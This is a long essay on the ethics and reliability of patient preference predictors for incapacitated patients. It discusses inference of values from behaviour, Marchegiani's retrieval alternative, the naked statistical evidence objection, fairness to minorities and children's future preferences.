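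Some stated wishes also rest on mistaken beliefs. In a national survey of older Swiss adults, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*) found that people who overestimated the survival rate were more likely to want CPR. Suppose 100 people say yes to CPR, but 20 of them would say no if they knew the real odds. Scored against stated wishes, a model that correctly predicts what all 100 would want with accurate information gets only 80%, while a model that predicts yes for everyone gets 100%.

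A demographic model can learn such mistakes without anyone noticing. People living without a partner were 8.2 points less likely to want CPR, and Vilpert and colleagues suggest that this may be because they knew more about how rarely it works. If so, a model that predicts CPR more often for people with partners is partly predicting who knows less about it. Rid and Wendler's plan would require explaining the odds to respondents before they answer, which should reduce this problem.

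*Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises predicting a few broad preferences and applying them in every setting. It argues that designers have treated predictors as technically sophisticated advance directives, and so have copied their insensitivity to context. Its case study is neuro-intensive care, where patients have severe acute brain injuries and decisions are urgent. On this view, a yes-or-no answer about CPR is the wrong thing to predict, and predicting it more accurately would still be of little use to the family. That goes a bit far, since a family with no other information could reasonably want to know even a broad preference. But the criticism is a good reason to test predictors on the decisions that a particular ward faces.

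To get closer to real cases, Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers could make predictions using only material from before that point, then compare the predictions with what the person says shortly before losing capacity. Patients facing an operation that may leave them sedated for days could take part, since they would be thinking about a real and imminent risk and their doctors could tell them the likely outcomes.

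Where possible, the researchers would ask patients again after recovery. If the prediction matched the patient's answers both times, that would be better evidence than any current study provides. A mismatch after recovery would not prove that the prediction had been wrong, because an illness can change what a person wants. The second check would also leave out everyone who dies or never regains capacity, including patients like S.

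## Do a person's past choices show what they value?

A predictor could match every choice a patient ever made and still be wrong about what the patient valued, because the same choice can have different causes.

Suppose a patient's notes show only that he declined an injected drug. He may have been unable to afford it, feared the needle, wrongly believed the drug was addictive, or felt he had lived long enough. Further choices could help separate these explanations. If the problem was cost, he will accept the drug when it is free. If it was the needle, he will accept a tablet, and if it was the false belief, he will accept the drug once a doctor has corrected it. If he refuses in all three cases, he probably objects to the treatment itself.

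Finding the cause still doesn't always show whether the refusal was a mistake. The false belief plainly was one, but a man who declines a drug because of its price may desperately want it, or he may prefer to leave the money to his children. Fear is even harder to judge, because a patient may see it as an obstacle to what he wants or as a good reason to say no.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

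Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is completely general. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

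Even an observer that already knew what a person would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function. For any behaviour, there is a possible planner that produces it whatever the reward function is, so every reward function is compatible with what the person does.

A man with a morbid fear of needles refuses a drip but would accept the same drug as a tablet. Each row of this table gives an explanation that fits both choices.

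| What he values | How he decides |
|---|---|
| Getting well | Sensibly, except when his fear of needles takes over |
| Getting well, but avoiding needles even more | Sensibly |
| Staying ill and, even more, having injections | By always picking the option he values least |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that would be the same whatever he valued |
| Doing exactly what he does | By picking whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

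Preferring the simplest explanation does not justify rejecting the last three rows, although most people would reject them at once. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account, and by that measure the absurd accounts are relatively simple. The one in which he wants to stay ill reverses the signs in a sensible account, which takes almost no extra code. The accounts in which he values nothing, or exactly what he does, need little more than a description of his behaviour, and every account must contain enough information to reproduce that. A realistic account must also specify which of his actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their claims about the absurd accounts for any reasonable programming language, but they support their claim about realistic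 accounts with informal arguments and call it a conjecture.

They also cite a proof of how much an observer who makes no further assumptions could lose. Suppose a doctor must give or withhold a treatment and has no idea which the patient values. Either decision could be the worst possible one. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to half of the worst possible loss, and no strategy can guarantee a lower one.

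More data would resolve some of the ordinary ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. For example, an observer could learn whether an ideally rational person wants a vase in the centre of the table or above a cup by watching them set many different tables. But the man's behaviour in new situations can't settle what he values, because accounts like those listed in the table could be given for anything he did.

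### Which assumptions would help?

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the observer lacks normative assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but people rely on them all the time. Nobody at the bedside seriously thinks that the man wants to be ill. Armstrong and Mindermann take people's frequent agreement in such judgments as a sign that people share assumptions. They hope that a few of these, together with enough data, would let an observer infer the rest.

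The choice formula that economists use already assumes that mistakes are random. Suppose the man values the drip one unit more than refusing it, and his consistency, k, is 1. The formula gives a 27% chance that he refuses it once by mistake. The chance of three refusals in a row is about 2%, and of ten about two in a million. A model that uses the formula would treat ten refusals as near proof that he does not value the drip. If a phobia caused all ten, that conclusion would be wrong, yet the model would assign it a higher probability with each new refusal.

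Other researchers list biases in advance, such as giving too little weight to the future, and estimate them together with the person's values. This can work well if the list is right. But someone has to decide whether a patient who skips dialysis for an evening with friends is showing a bias or a considered preference.

For patients, the most useful assumption may be that people's calm statements about their own choices are evidence of which choices were mistakes. If the man told his sister that he was ashamed of his fear and wished he could have had the drip, most people would count the fear as an obstacle. But his remark is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. It is evidence about his values only if we assume that people usually mean such things.

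### The choice or the commitment?

The differences between the accounts in the table matter because Earp and colleagues, in their answer to Schwan, want a predictor to follow the patient's deeper commitments where these differ from the choice the patient would make. If the goal were only to predict choices, any of the accounts would do, since they all predict the same ones.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) treats substituted judgment as a question about what the patient would have decided. Earp and colleagues reject that target. They expect it to agree with their own in most cases, but the two differ for the man who fears needles.

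Their answer requires deciding how much of the man's aversion to needles counts as something he values. Suppose recovery is worth 3 units to him and the aversion takes away 5. With k at 1, the formula predicts that he accepts a tablet 95% of the time and a drip 12% of the time. A system could estimate the 3 and the 5 from enough of his choices. If the whole aversion counts, the drip is worth −2 to him and the doctor should withhold it. If none of it counts, the drip is worth 3. The drip is worth giving only if less than 60% of the aversion counts, and no record of his choices can show whether the right figure is 20% or 90%.

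In this example, though, the low figure is easy to defend because the man is unconscious and won't feel the needle. Asking what he would choose if he were awake would give weight to a fear he won't experience. The low figure would be harder to defend if he were likely to wake in terror with the drip in his arm, because his distress would be a real harm even if he regarded the fear as irrational.

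In other work, on why decision-making capacity matters, Schwan separates two concerns that people conflate as autonomy: authenticity, which is whether a choice fits the person's commitments, and sovereignty, which is whether the person controls what is theirs to control. While the man was awake and had capacity, treatment would have fit his commitments better, but he was entitled to refuse it. Now that he is unconscious he can't exercise control, which is one reason to give authenticity more weight. But if he had written a directive refusing all needles, even when unconscious, a doctor who gave him the drip would be overruling a decision he had made about this situation. The needle example supports Earp and colleagues' answer partly because he left no such instruction.

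### What aiming at commitments costs

A system that tries to learn a person's commitments has to judge which of their choices were mistakes, and people disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A developer who finds a patient's religion baffling could easily build a system that attributes the patient's refusal of a blood transfusion to fear or social pressure, when the patient would see it as the clearest expression of her values.

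The judgment is also hard to make for people whose commitments are unclear. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* summarises Brudney's argument that asking what the patient would choose can lead to the morally wrong answer. He thinks how much substituted judgment matters depends on how consistent the patient's values were with each other and over time, how far the patient endorsed them on reflection, and how committed the patient was to them. Considering these factors could stop a predictor from attributing deep commitments to someone who had none, but it requires much more information than whether the patient said yes or no to treatment. White (2017), in *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics*, reports that bioethicists often consider authenticity too strict a condition to use in practice.

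Researchers would also lose their usual way of measuring accuracy. Suppose 10 of 100 volunteers say they would refuse a drip, only because of a fear they wish they didn't have. A system that is right about everyone's commitments would disagree with those ten answers and score 90%, but so could a system that makes ten serious mistakes about other people.

One remedy would be to have the volunteers review their answers and say which ones doctors should follow if the volunteers lost capacity. This is probably the best standard available, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

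Patients could do the same for themselves while they still have capacity. Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal by Ballantyne and Style to have a P4 draft an advance directive for the person to approve or correct. A needle-phobic patient could strike out his own refusals. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a 2026 paper, a prediction from digital traces differs in kind from a preference that a patient has formed, thought about and authorised for later use. Approving the draft would turn the prediction into such a preference, but this would not help someone like S, who never had the chance to approve one.

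### Posts, records and questionnaires

How well a system can tell values from errors depends on the data it learns from. Social media is the most criticised source. Several critics quoted by Earp and colleagues argue that people post a curated version of themselves and that fear of judgment influences what they say in public. Earp and colleagues reply that some people find it easier to express their "true self" online. They cite research in which people who felt this way posted more often on Facebook and shared more revealing and emotional material. A system might therefore be able to tell whose posts to trust more.

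That is worth testing, but the research measured how people felt about their posts, not whether the posts matched their medical wishes. Someone can write openly about a divorce and never write honestly about illness. Earp and colleagues make the stronger point that advance care planning has the same problem. A father who discusses his wishes in front of his children may stress family and religion and not mention how much he values his independence.

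Sharadin points out in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* that developers would also have to decide which emails and posts to include, and from which platforms. Each reasonable answer produces a different model, the models will disagree about some patients, and he sees no principled way for clinicians to choose between them. Tests on volunteers could show which choice of material works best on average, but not whether it was right for S, who may have been most candid in messages that the best model leaves out.

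The tone of a remark also matters. *Grounds for surrogate decision-making in Japanese clinical practice* describes a surrogate whose decisions never wavered because the patient had been clear beforehand. The two had often talked half-jokingly about when the patient would die, and the patient had mentioned not wanting to live connected to machines. Someone who took part in those conversations can tell how serious the patient was, but a model with only a transcript may not be able to. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports a warning from the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish.

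Past treatment decisions avoid some of these problems because the person had to live with the result. But they depend on what was on offer, what it cost, and what the doctor said. The notes may record only "declined", as in the opening example.

Hypothetical questions can control for all of that. *Unlocking Patient Preferences* (2025), a commentary on using choice tasks with individual patients, suggests that they help to show which trade-offs a person is willing to make, but raises concerns about the burden on patients and the relevance of imaginary scenarios. Imagining a treatment can also remove the feelings that drive a real choice. The needle-phobic man might well accept the drip if asked hypothetically. His answer would be a wrong prediction of what he would do, but it may be better evidence of his commitments than his refusal in hospital. For someone who imagines that chemotherapy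 will be bearable and then finds that it isn't, the real choice is the better guide. A system that always favours one kind of evidence will be wrong about one of these patients.

### Do preferences last?

Even good evidence of what a person values can go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a review that found most people's end-of-life preferences stayed the same when their health changed, but preferences changed unpredictably in about 30% of patients.

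Changes of mind could make a predictor much less accurate. Suppose a system learns from old material and correctly predicts what 80% of people wanted when they wrote it. If 30% of them have since switched between yes and no, and the switches are unrelated to the system's errors, its predictions are now right for only 62% of them (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could have an advantage here, because it could include material from a patient's last few weeks, while a directive may be many years old.

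These figures describe preferences, and a preference can change while the value behind it stays the same. A man who wants to live until his daughter's wedding will accept a harsh treatment before it and may refuse the same treatment afterward. A system could predict that change if it had learned what he cared about, but not if it had learned only his earlier preference. This is a good argument for trying to learn a patient's commitments, but the 30% figure doesn't show how many changes are of this kind and how many reflect a change in values.

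*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that a model may predict what a patient thought about a future condition but not what the patient would think once in it. For S, a P4 could at best predict what S thought beforehand. When an incapacitated patient can still communicate, Earp and colleagues recommend asking about the patient's current attitudes, which may be clues to earlier ones and may deserve weight in their own right.

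### Marchegiani's dilemma

If choices and messages are such ambiguous evidence, perhaps a family should see the evidence itself rather than a model's conclusion. This thought is behind Marchegiani's dilemma, in which a P4 is unnecessary if the patient's records contain relevant evidence and unhelpful if they don't.

Her argument starts from the premise that a P4 is supposed to predict something close to what the patient would have chosen, and to base that prediction on evidence about the individual, not on correlations in the population. She counts evidence as being about the individual only if it expresses the patient's own beliefs, values or commitments, so membership in a demographic group does not qualify.

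She illustrates the dilemma with the case of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived on life support. In one version, Alice had discussed a right-to-die story with a close friend a month earlier and written that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 trained on this exchange would predict that Alice would refuse life support. The prediction is correct, but it leaves out that the message was recent, that she sent it to someone she trusted, and that it came from a long and thoughtful conversation.

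In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant. The P4 still produces an answer, and nothing in the answer shows that it has no basis in her life. If the P4 also imitates her style, her family may take that as a sign that the wish is hers. Training the model on her messages would make it good at sounding like her, which is a different task from predicting her medical choices. Sharadin makes a similar point with climate models, which are also built to predict, though nobody would expect them to predict what a patient wants.

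Marchegiani's Patient Preference Retriever would use vector search. Software splits the patient's messages into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A language model then rewrites the medical question as two first-person statements, one asking for life support and one refusing it, and the system finds the passages closest in meaning to each.

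For the man with the fear of needles, this search might work better than a model trained on his choices, because it could find both his refusals and the message telling his sister he was ashamed of them. His family could then judge whether the fear kept him from doing what he wanted or was a reason for refusing that he would stand by.

### When weak clues add up

The dilemma is strongest when the evidence is either one clear statement or nothing at all. Most people's messages probably fall in between. Suppose S never mentioned life support but made ten remarks, such as hating to be fussed over or admiring an uncle who stopped treatment, and each remark is 1.5 times as common among people who would refuse tube feeding as among people who would want it. Starting from even odds, one such remark raises the probability of refusal to 60%. Five independent remarks raise it to 88%, and ten to 98%.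 If seven of the ten pointed towards refusal and three pointed equally strongly the other way, the probability would be 84%.

None of the ten remarks would justify a decision by itself, and a relative reading them one by one might reasonably dismiss each, but a model could combine them. The retriever might miss them because it searches for passages that closely resemble a statement about life support.

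However, the calculation depends on the remarks being independent. If S wrote all ten in the same miserable week, they may provide little more evidence than one remark, which would put the figure nearer 60% than 98%. A relative who remembers that week would know this, but a fine-tuned model has no obvious way to account for it unless developers keep the dates and the model learns to use them.

The figure of 1.5, too, can only come from other people's remarks and choices. Marchegiani could reply that the prediction therefore rests on population correlations, as it does in her example of the patient who orders Chinese food and watches horror films. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. But S cares about not being fussed over, and Marchegiani counts religious and cultural values that shape medical choices as relevant evidence, so indirect evidence can be relevant under her definition. Whether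 it matters morally that a clue expresses a value is a separate question from whether it improves the prediction.

The retriever also relies on weak clues. In Marchegiani's sample output for Alice, the evidence against life-sustaining treatment includes her registration as an organ donor, and the evidence for it includes an email telling new colleagues that her faith is a big part of who she is. Neither is about life support, and someone can register as a donor and still want doctors to do everything to save her. The family would have to weigh and combine these items without help.

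Marchegiani extends the dilemma to choice experiments and says reading people's responses directly would be better. This seems wrong, because a relative who looked through a colitis patient's nine choices would struggle to see how much the patient minded a stoma, but a statistical model can estimate this.

She concedes, in a note, that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question. She would want it to beat both the retriever and human surrogates, by enough to make up for being less transparent. Researchers could test this with volunteers who have capacity. They would give some of the volunteers' relatives the retrieved passages and others a P4's prediction, then compare the relatives' guesses with what the volunteers say. The most informative volunteers would be people like S, who have written a great deal but never about the decision in question.

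## Is it disrespectful to decide for someone from statistics about others?

Even if tests showed that a PPP was right more often than relatives, including about people like S, her parents might object that the prediction came from strangers' answers and had nothing to do with their daughter. Philosophers have compared this objection to an old puzzle about evidence in court.

### The gatecrashers

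*Statistical evidence and the problem of specification* traces the best-known version of the puzzle to a 1977 book by Cohen. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator, John, for gatecrashing, and their only evidence is that he was there. Since 501 people did not pay, the probability that John is one of them is 50.1%. In a civil case, the side that sues normally has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, so the organisers should win. But the same argument would let them win against every other spectator, including the 499 who paid.

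A larger majority doesn't seem to help. If 990 people had climbed the fence, a court would still want evidence about John himself, such as a witness who saw him do it. Yet it might well accept a witness who is right only 70% of the time. The head count is naked statistical evidence, which bears on a person only because they belong to a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes such cases as a key challenge for analysing legal proof in terms of probability.

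### Sharadin's argument

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, argues that whatever we say about such verdicts, we should also say about a PPP. His own example is a bus company that runs 99% of a city's blue buses, but the argument works equally well with the gatecrashers:

1. A PPP infers what a patient wants from facts such as age and education, and the only link between the two is a correlation among other people.
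2. Courts, and most people's moral intuitions, treat such evidence as inadequate for a verdict against an individual, even when it makes the verdict very probable.
3. A decision about an incapacitated patient's treatment also depends on a morally serious conclusion about an individual.
4. So if naked statistical evidence is a real problem in court, it is a real problem for a PPP.

Earp and colleagues list Sharadin among the PPP's critics, but his conclusion is conditional, and in 2018 he was inclined to think there was no real problem in either place. He sounded more worried in his 2024 commentary on the P4, where he compares the PPP to statistical sentencing. In that practice, an offender's sentence depends partly on statistics such as how often people of the same race reoffend.

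To show that medicine can cause the same discomfort, Sharadin imagines that you have written an advance directive refusing extensive palliative care in exactly your present situation. The hospital gives you the care anyway, because 99.94% of people with your demographics would want it. Nobody proposes using a PPP this way, but explaining what would be wrong with it is surprisingly hard.

If the hospital ignores your directive, you can't necessarily complain that you are less likely to get what you want, because people make mistakes about their own preferences. Of 10,000 people like you, only 6 would not want the care. If 1 in 1,000 of the others refused it in a directive by mistake, there would be about 10 mistaken refusals and at most 6 genuine ones. Sharadin also supposes that you cared about the directive only as a way to get the treatment you want, so you can't complain merely that the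 hospital ignored it, though many people would still feel wronged.

But the hospital may wrong you by overruling your directive, rather than by using statistics to do it. You were entitled to make that decision, mistaken or not, and overruling it fails to respect what Schwan calls sovereignty. The hospital would wrong you in the same way if it relied on your sister's confident claim that you hadn't meant what you wrote. S made no decision about tube feeding, so a PPP could not overrule one.

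### Would the evidence have been different?

The head count may be inadequate because it would have been almost the same if John had paid. In the version with 990 gatecrashers, the number would have fallen to 989, and the organisers could have brought the same case. But a witness at the fence would probably not have named John if he had come in through the gate. In *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, Enoch and Fisher call this dependence on what actually happened "sensitivity" and use it to explain why courts distrust statistical evidence.

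Philosophers dispute the explanation. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples and objects that it would make every wrongful conviction someone's fault. If proper evidence has to be evidence that would have been missing had the defendant been innocent, no court could convict an innocent person on proper evidence, yet this can happen when an honest and careful witness is wrong.

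A PPP that uses only age, sex and education lacks sensitivity, because none of these would have been different if S had wanted tube feeding to continue. The PPP that Rid and Wendler planned would do somewhat better because it also uses religion and attitudes, which might have been different if her wishes had been different.

Relatives, too, often fail to predict when a patient will make an unusual choice. In the stroke study, surrogates missed most of these patients. Few people would call it disrespectful to ask a husband for his view, although he may be no better than statistics at identifying when his wife's choice would be unusual.

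Sensitivity also matters in court for a reason that does not apply to S. If being at the rodeo were enough to lose the case, the law would give John no reason to buy a ticket. Nobody is trying to give S a reason to want one treatment rather than another. If doctors rely on insensitive evidence, she loses the chance that they will notice if she is unusual. That can be a serious loss, as the calculations about shrinkage showed, but it is a loss of accuracy, which only better evidence about her can remedy.

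### Treating someone as an individual

Another explanation is that deciding from statistics treats a person's preferences as if group membership had caused them. S might say that she reached her views by thinking, not by being a woman of a certain age. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of research on preference predictors, describes the legal objection similarly, as the worry that correlation does not imply causation.

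But someone can predict a preference without claiming anything about its cause. In Sharadin's example, a dinner guest learns that listeners of National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, tend to prefer wine to ale, so he brings wine to a host who listens to the station. If he tells her only that he knows she listens, she may be offended, because it sounds as though he thinks listening gave her a taste for wine. Sharadin thinks it would be unreasonable for her to stay offended if he explains that he wanted to bring something she would like and was relying on a correlation.

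That seems right about causes, but people can mean something else by being treated as an individual. The guest could have asked his host what she drinks, and she could fairly complain that he didn't bother. The same complaint would be far more serious from a patient. In this sense, respecting S requires a reasonable effort to find evidence about her before relying on evidence about other people. A hospital would fail to meet this requirement if it consulted a PPP before phoning her husband, but not if it had first spoken to everyone who knew her and learned nothing useful.

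The purpose of the inference also matters. A verdict against John makes him pay because of evidence about what other people did, and if he bought a ticket, he has good reason to object. A prediction about S is meant to get her what she wants, so she has reason to want her doctors to use the surveys if they have nothing better.

### When there is nothing else to go on

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler defend the PPP, which Wendler helped to propose, against this objection. They argue that it differs from the naked statistics that courts reject, but they don't try to settle whether courts are right to reject them.

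Jardas and colleagues point out that a PPP would use every available predictor, not a single statistic. This helps less than it might seem. If the organisers showed that John is 20 and that 20-year-olds climbed the fence more often than others, he would be more likely to have climbed it, but the evidence would still be about other people. Jardas and colleagues also argue that in most of the ways a hospital might use a PPP, the family could correct its prediction with what they know about the patient. That is a better answer, although a family that knows nothing relevant may in practice just follow the prediction.

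They also note that the law presumes John is not liable until the organisers prove otherwise, so a court that finds the evidence too weak can leave things as they were. Doctors often have no such option. If a patient with moderate Alzheimer disease needs a ventilator to survive pneumonia, doctors must either use it or not, and according to Jardas and colleagues neither choice is the default in most such cases. They accept that some treatments, such as CPR, are the default unless there is clear reason to think the patient opposed them. Those cases are more like the court's, and it would be reasonable to require stronger evidence than the preferences of a bare majority of strangers before withholding treatment. Some people would say the same about S, who is already receiving tube feeding.

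The objection is weakest for a patient who has no relatives or friends and has left no record of any wishes, because ignoring statistics about others would not make the decision any more personal. A PPP could then use only what doctors learn by examining the patient, so its evidence would be as naked as possible. Jardas and colleagues argue that this is also where a PPP would be most valuable. Suppose surveys find that 80% of people like this patient would refuse a treatment. Withholding it would match such patients' wishes 80% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin and 20% for always treating.

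Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions on Behalf of Unrepresented Patients?*, discusses a patient of this kind and raises three connected problems. Designers must choose which facts to put into the model, they must choose how much weight to give each one, and several sets of choices may be equally reasonable. One model might use age and illness and estimate a 60% chance of refusal, while another that adds ethnicity estimates 45%. When reasonable models disagree like this, doctors should probably treat the patient's wishes as unknown and decide based on clinical interests. But this is no reason to ignore the surveys when every reasonable model gives much the same answer.

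### Evidence the patient would accept

O'Neil has proposed a condition that would allow only some statistics. As Earp and colleagues describe it, a prediction should use information that the patient would consider appropriately related to how their preferences formed, or at least would not reject as inappropriate.

It matters a great deal which of these the condition requires. S might accept that her age is relevant, since a 26-year-old facing decades in a vegetative state may see it differently from an 85-year-old facing a year or two. She probably wouldn't think that her insurance status, which a PPP might also use, had shaped her wishes at all. A model that used it would fail the stricter requirement but might pass the weaker one, because most people have never considered whether their insurance status should count and may not mind.

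The condition is less demanding than John's view that decisions should follow the patient's own reasons, since S could accept her age as evidence without treating it as a reason. But someone then also has to predict what she would have accepted, with even less evidence to go on. People who still have capacity could say which information they want a predictor to use.

Respecting the answer can make the prediction less accurate. Jardas and colleagues imagine a patient who did not want her place of birth to influence decisions about her. The PPP's prediction has a 75% chance of being right if her surrogate lets it use her birthplace, and a 55% chance if not. O'Neil's condition would exclude her birthplace, and so make her considerably less likely to get the treatment she wants. Some patients would accept that lower chance, but it seems wrong to impose it on those who never expressed an objection.

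Earp and colleagues argue that a P4 satisfies the condition better than a PPP because its information comes from the individual. But whether it does depends on what information each predictor uses. A PPP could satisfy the condition if it used S's religion, and a P4 might not if it relied on her takeaway orders.

### Does a personal model avoid the objection?

Earp and colleagues (2026) present the P4 partly as an answer to critics who demanded evidence about the individual, and it does answer part of their complaint. If S had wanted tube feeding to continue, she would probably have written some different things, so her emails can reflect her wishes in a way that her age can't.

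But a P4 still relies on other people's writing to interpret those emails. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* points out that even predictions from extensive personal data depend on correlations.

Courts already deal with this mixed kind of evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, blood at a crime scene matches the defendant's, and 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. If there was a 1% chance beforehand that the blood was his, the match raises it to only about 17%. The blood is evidence about him, but how much it proves depends on how common the match is among other people. S's emails are similar. Interpreting them by what other people usually mean can't be disrespectful in itself, since her husband does the same.

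A more serious problem is that other people's views can outweigh the patient's own words without anyone noticing. Suppose a P4's base model implies that 80% of women like S would refuse tube feeding. Someone who would want it is three times as likely to write emails like hers as someone who would refuse. Her emails therefore lower the odds of refusal from 4:1 to 4:3, a probability of 57%. The P4 still predicts refusal, although her writing as a whole is evidence that she would want tube feeding.

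An estimate of 57% may be sensible, but a family who heard that it came from a model of S, trained on her emails, could easily think that she had practically told them to stop. Developers could test how personal such a model is by rewriting a volunteer's messages to express the opposite values and checking whether the prediction changes. If it rarely does, the model is relying on naked statistics even though it was trained on personal data.

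Evidence drawn only from a person's own past can prompt a similar complaint. If John had climbed the fence at nine of the last ten rodeos, a court would still hesitate to find against him on his record alone. A patient who has accepted nine treatments out of ten might also resent the assumption that she will accept the next. Jardas and colleagues mention this version of the objection but do not discuss it. This version suggests that some of the unease is about being predictable at all, and that more personal data would make this unease worse.

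### How errors fall on minorities

A model can apply the same rule to everyone and still serve some groups much worse than others. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 200 shared a religious commitment that made them more likely to want treatment. A model without information about religion predicts refusal for everyone, so it is wrong about 65% of the religious patients and only 15% of the others. Using religion lowers the error rate for religious patients to 35% and leaves the rate for the others at 15%. In this example, leaving out religion would give the minority more treatment decisions they don't want, even though it might look more respectful. Anyone who objects both to judging people by their group and to unequal errors has to decide which objection matters more.

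Using group membership helps only if the data describe the minority correctly. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, warns that models trained on population data may underrepresent the values of minorities, and that medical records often say too little about what marginalised patients want. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, which tells staff not to attempt CPR. Ahmad attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on these records would predict that Black patients are less likely to want a DNR order. Some of them would not want one, but others may lack an order only because no doctor raised the subject, or because they did not trust the doctor who did.

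One proposed remedy, demographic parity, would make the system recommend DNR orders at the same rate for every group. Ahmad argues that this could erase real differences. If 60% of one group and 40% of another want a DNR order, recommending one to 50% of each group will be wrong for at least 10% of each group.

Ahmad argues that equalising error rates would not be enough either, because wrongly withholding CPR is worse than wrongly attempting it. He suggests penalising the first error more heavily when training the model. If that error counts as three times as bad, the system should recommend a DNR order only when the probability that the patient wants one is above 75%. A patient with a 70% probability of wanting one would then get CPR that she probably doesn't want. That policy may be right for resuscitation, but it depends on a judgment about which mistake is worse, and patients disagree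 about that too. S might have thought that years of unwanted tube feeding were worse than an early death.

Ahmad expects models based on an individual's own data to do much better for minorities. But they could still be wrong about a patient whose culture is rare in the base model's training text. Earp and colleagues cite a proposal to adapt the P4 to the language and medical culture of China. Ahmad writes that in Confucian tradition, families typically make end-of-life decisions together. If a patient from such a family wrote that she would leave every decision to her children, a model trained mainly on Western writing might treat this as the lack of a view, when her view was that they should decide.

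### Children without settled values

A newborn baby has no considered values, so statistics about other people can't misrepresent them. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* examines whether a predictor could instead estimate what a child will want in the future. For very young children, the predictor might have only population data.

For a baby, the complaint about ignoring the individual's own values has little force, but the usual defence of group statistics is also weaker. Surveys are evidence about wishes that S may really have had, whereas for a baby they can only be evidence about an older person who does not exist yet, and the treatment may affect who that person becomes. The paper concludes that predicted future preferences can't support substituted judgment as it works for adults, though they could help in judging a child's best interests.

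Even that use is problematic, because some preferences are self-reinforcing. Suppose 90% of people who had an operation as children are later glad they had it, and 90% of those who didn't have it are glad they didn't. The statistics would then support whatever the parents chose. Evidence about life-saving treatment is also one-sided, since children who die without it cannot say whether they would have endorsed the decision.

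Older children have views, though those views may change. The paper describes Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure who refuses a transplant, although her doctors expect her to die within months without one. The real girl behind the case later accepted the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad she had changed her mind. Suppose a predictor showed that 90% of children who refuse a transplant later wish they had accepted it. If Hannah has the capacity of an adult, then on the standard view of adult decisions, even certainty that she would regret her refusal would not justify overriding it. It would make no difference whether the prediction came from data about other children or from her own diary.

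The paper argues that the case for prediction is strongest for children who lack full capacity now but will gain it later, and that prediction is probably inappropriate for children who never will. Nobody could check a prediction of what such a child would want with capacity, and children without the same impairment or illness may come to value quite different things. Doctors should decide in these children's best interests and give some weight to what the children want now.

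## Must a prediction follow the person's own reasons?

A prediction of what a patient wants can be correct without being based on her reasons for wanting it. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness is unconscious after a road accident and has lost a lot of blood. Her Christian denomination teaches its followers to refuse blood transfusions. Two computer programs predict that she would refuse one. The first uses only her home town, a small place where 90% of adults refuse transfusions because most belong to the same congregation. The second uses only what she has written about her faith.

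Both programs are right, but they stop agreeing as soon as something about her changes.

| Her situation | What she would want | Prediction from her home town | Prediction from her stated faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a practising Witness | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| She left the faith last year and wrote about it | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| She is a practising Witness but has moved to another town | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
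| She left the faith but is now afraid of infected blood | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

Critics of preference predictors often make three demands at once. They want the prediction to match what the patient would choose and to be reasons-responsive, meaning that it would change if the considerations that mattered to her changed. They also want whoever makes the prediction to understand those considerations.

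A predictor can meet one of these demands and fail another. The home-town program matches her choice in two of the four rows, but it doesn't use her reasons in any of them. The faith program responds to her faith, but the last row shows that it can follow one of her reasons without following all of them. It also understands nothing, since it could be a single rule that predicts refusal whenever someone writes that she is a Witness. Her sister, who shares the faith, may understand her very well and still guess wrong about a procedure they never discussed, such as using a machine to collect a patient's own blood during surgery and return it.

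### Reasons the patient would endorse

The philosopher Stephen John has made the best-known case for following the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues cite him for the strict view that only her own reasons, values and evidence should count.

John starts from the fact that nobody chooses everything that shaped them. He imagines Jane, whose churchgoing upbringing influenced many of her views about life and death. As an adult she thinks the religion through and decides it is true. Her upbringing caused her preferences, but she still acts on them autonomously because she endorses them.

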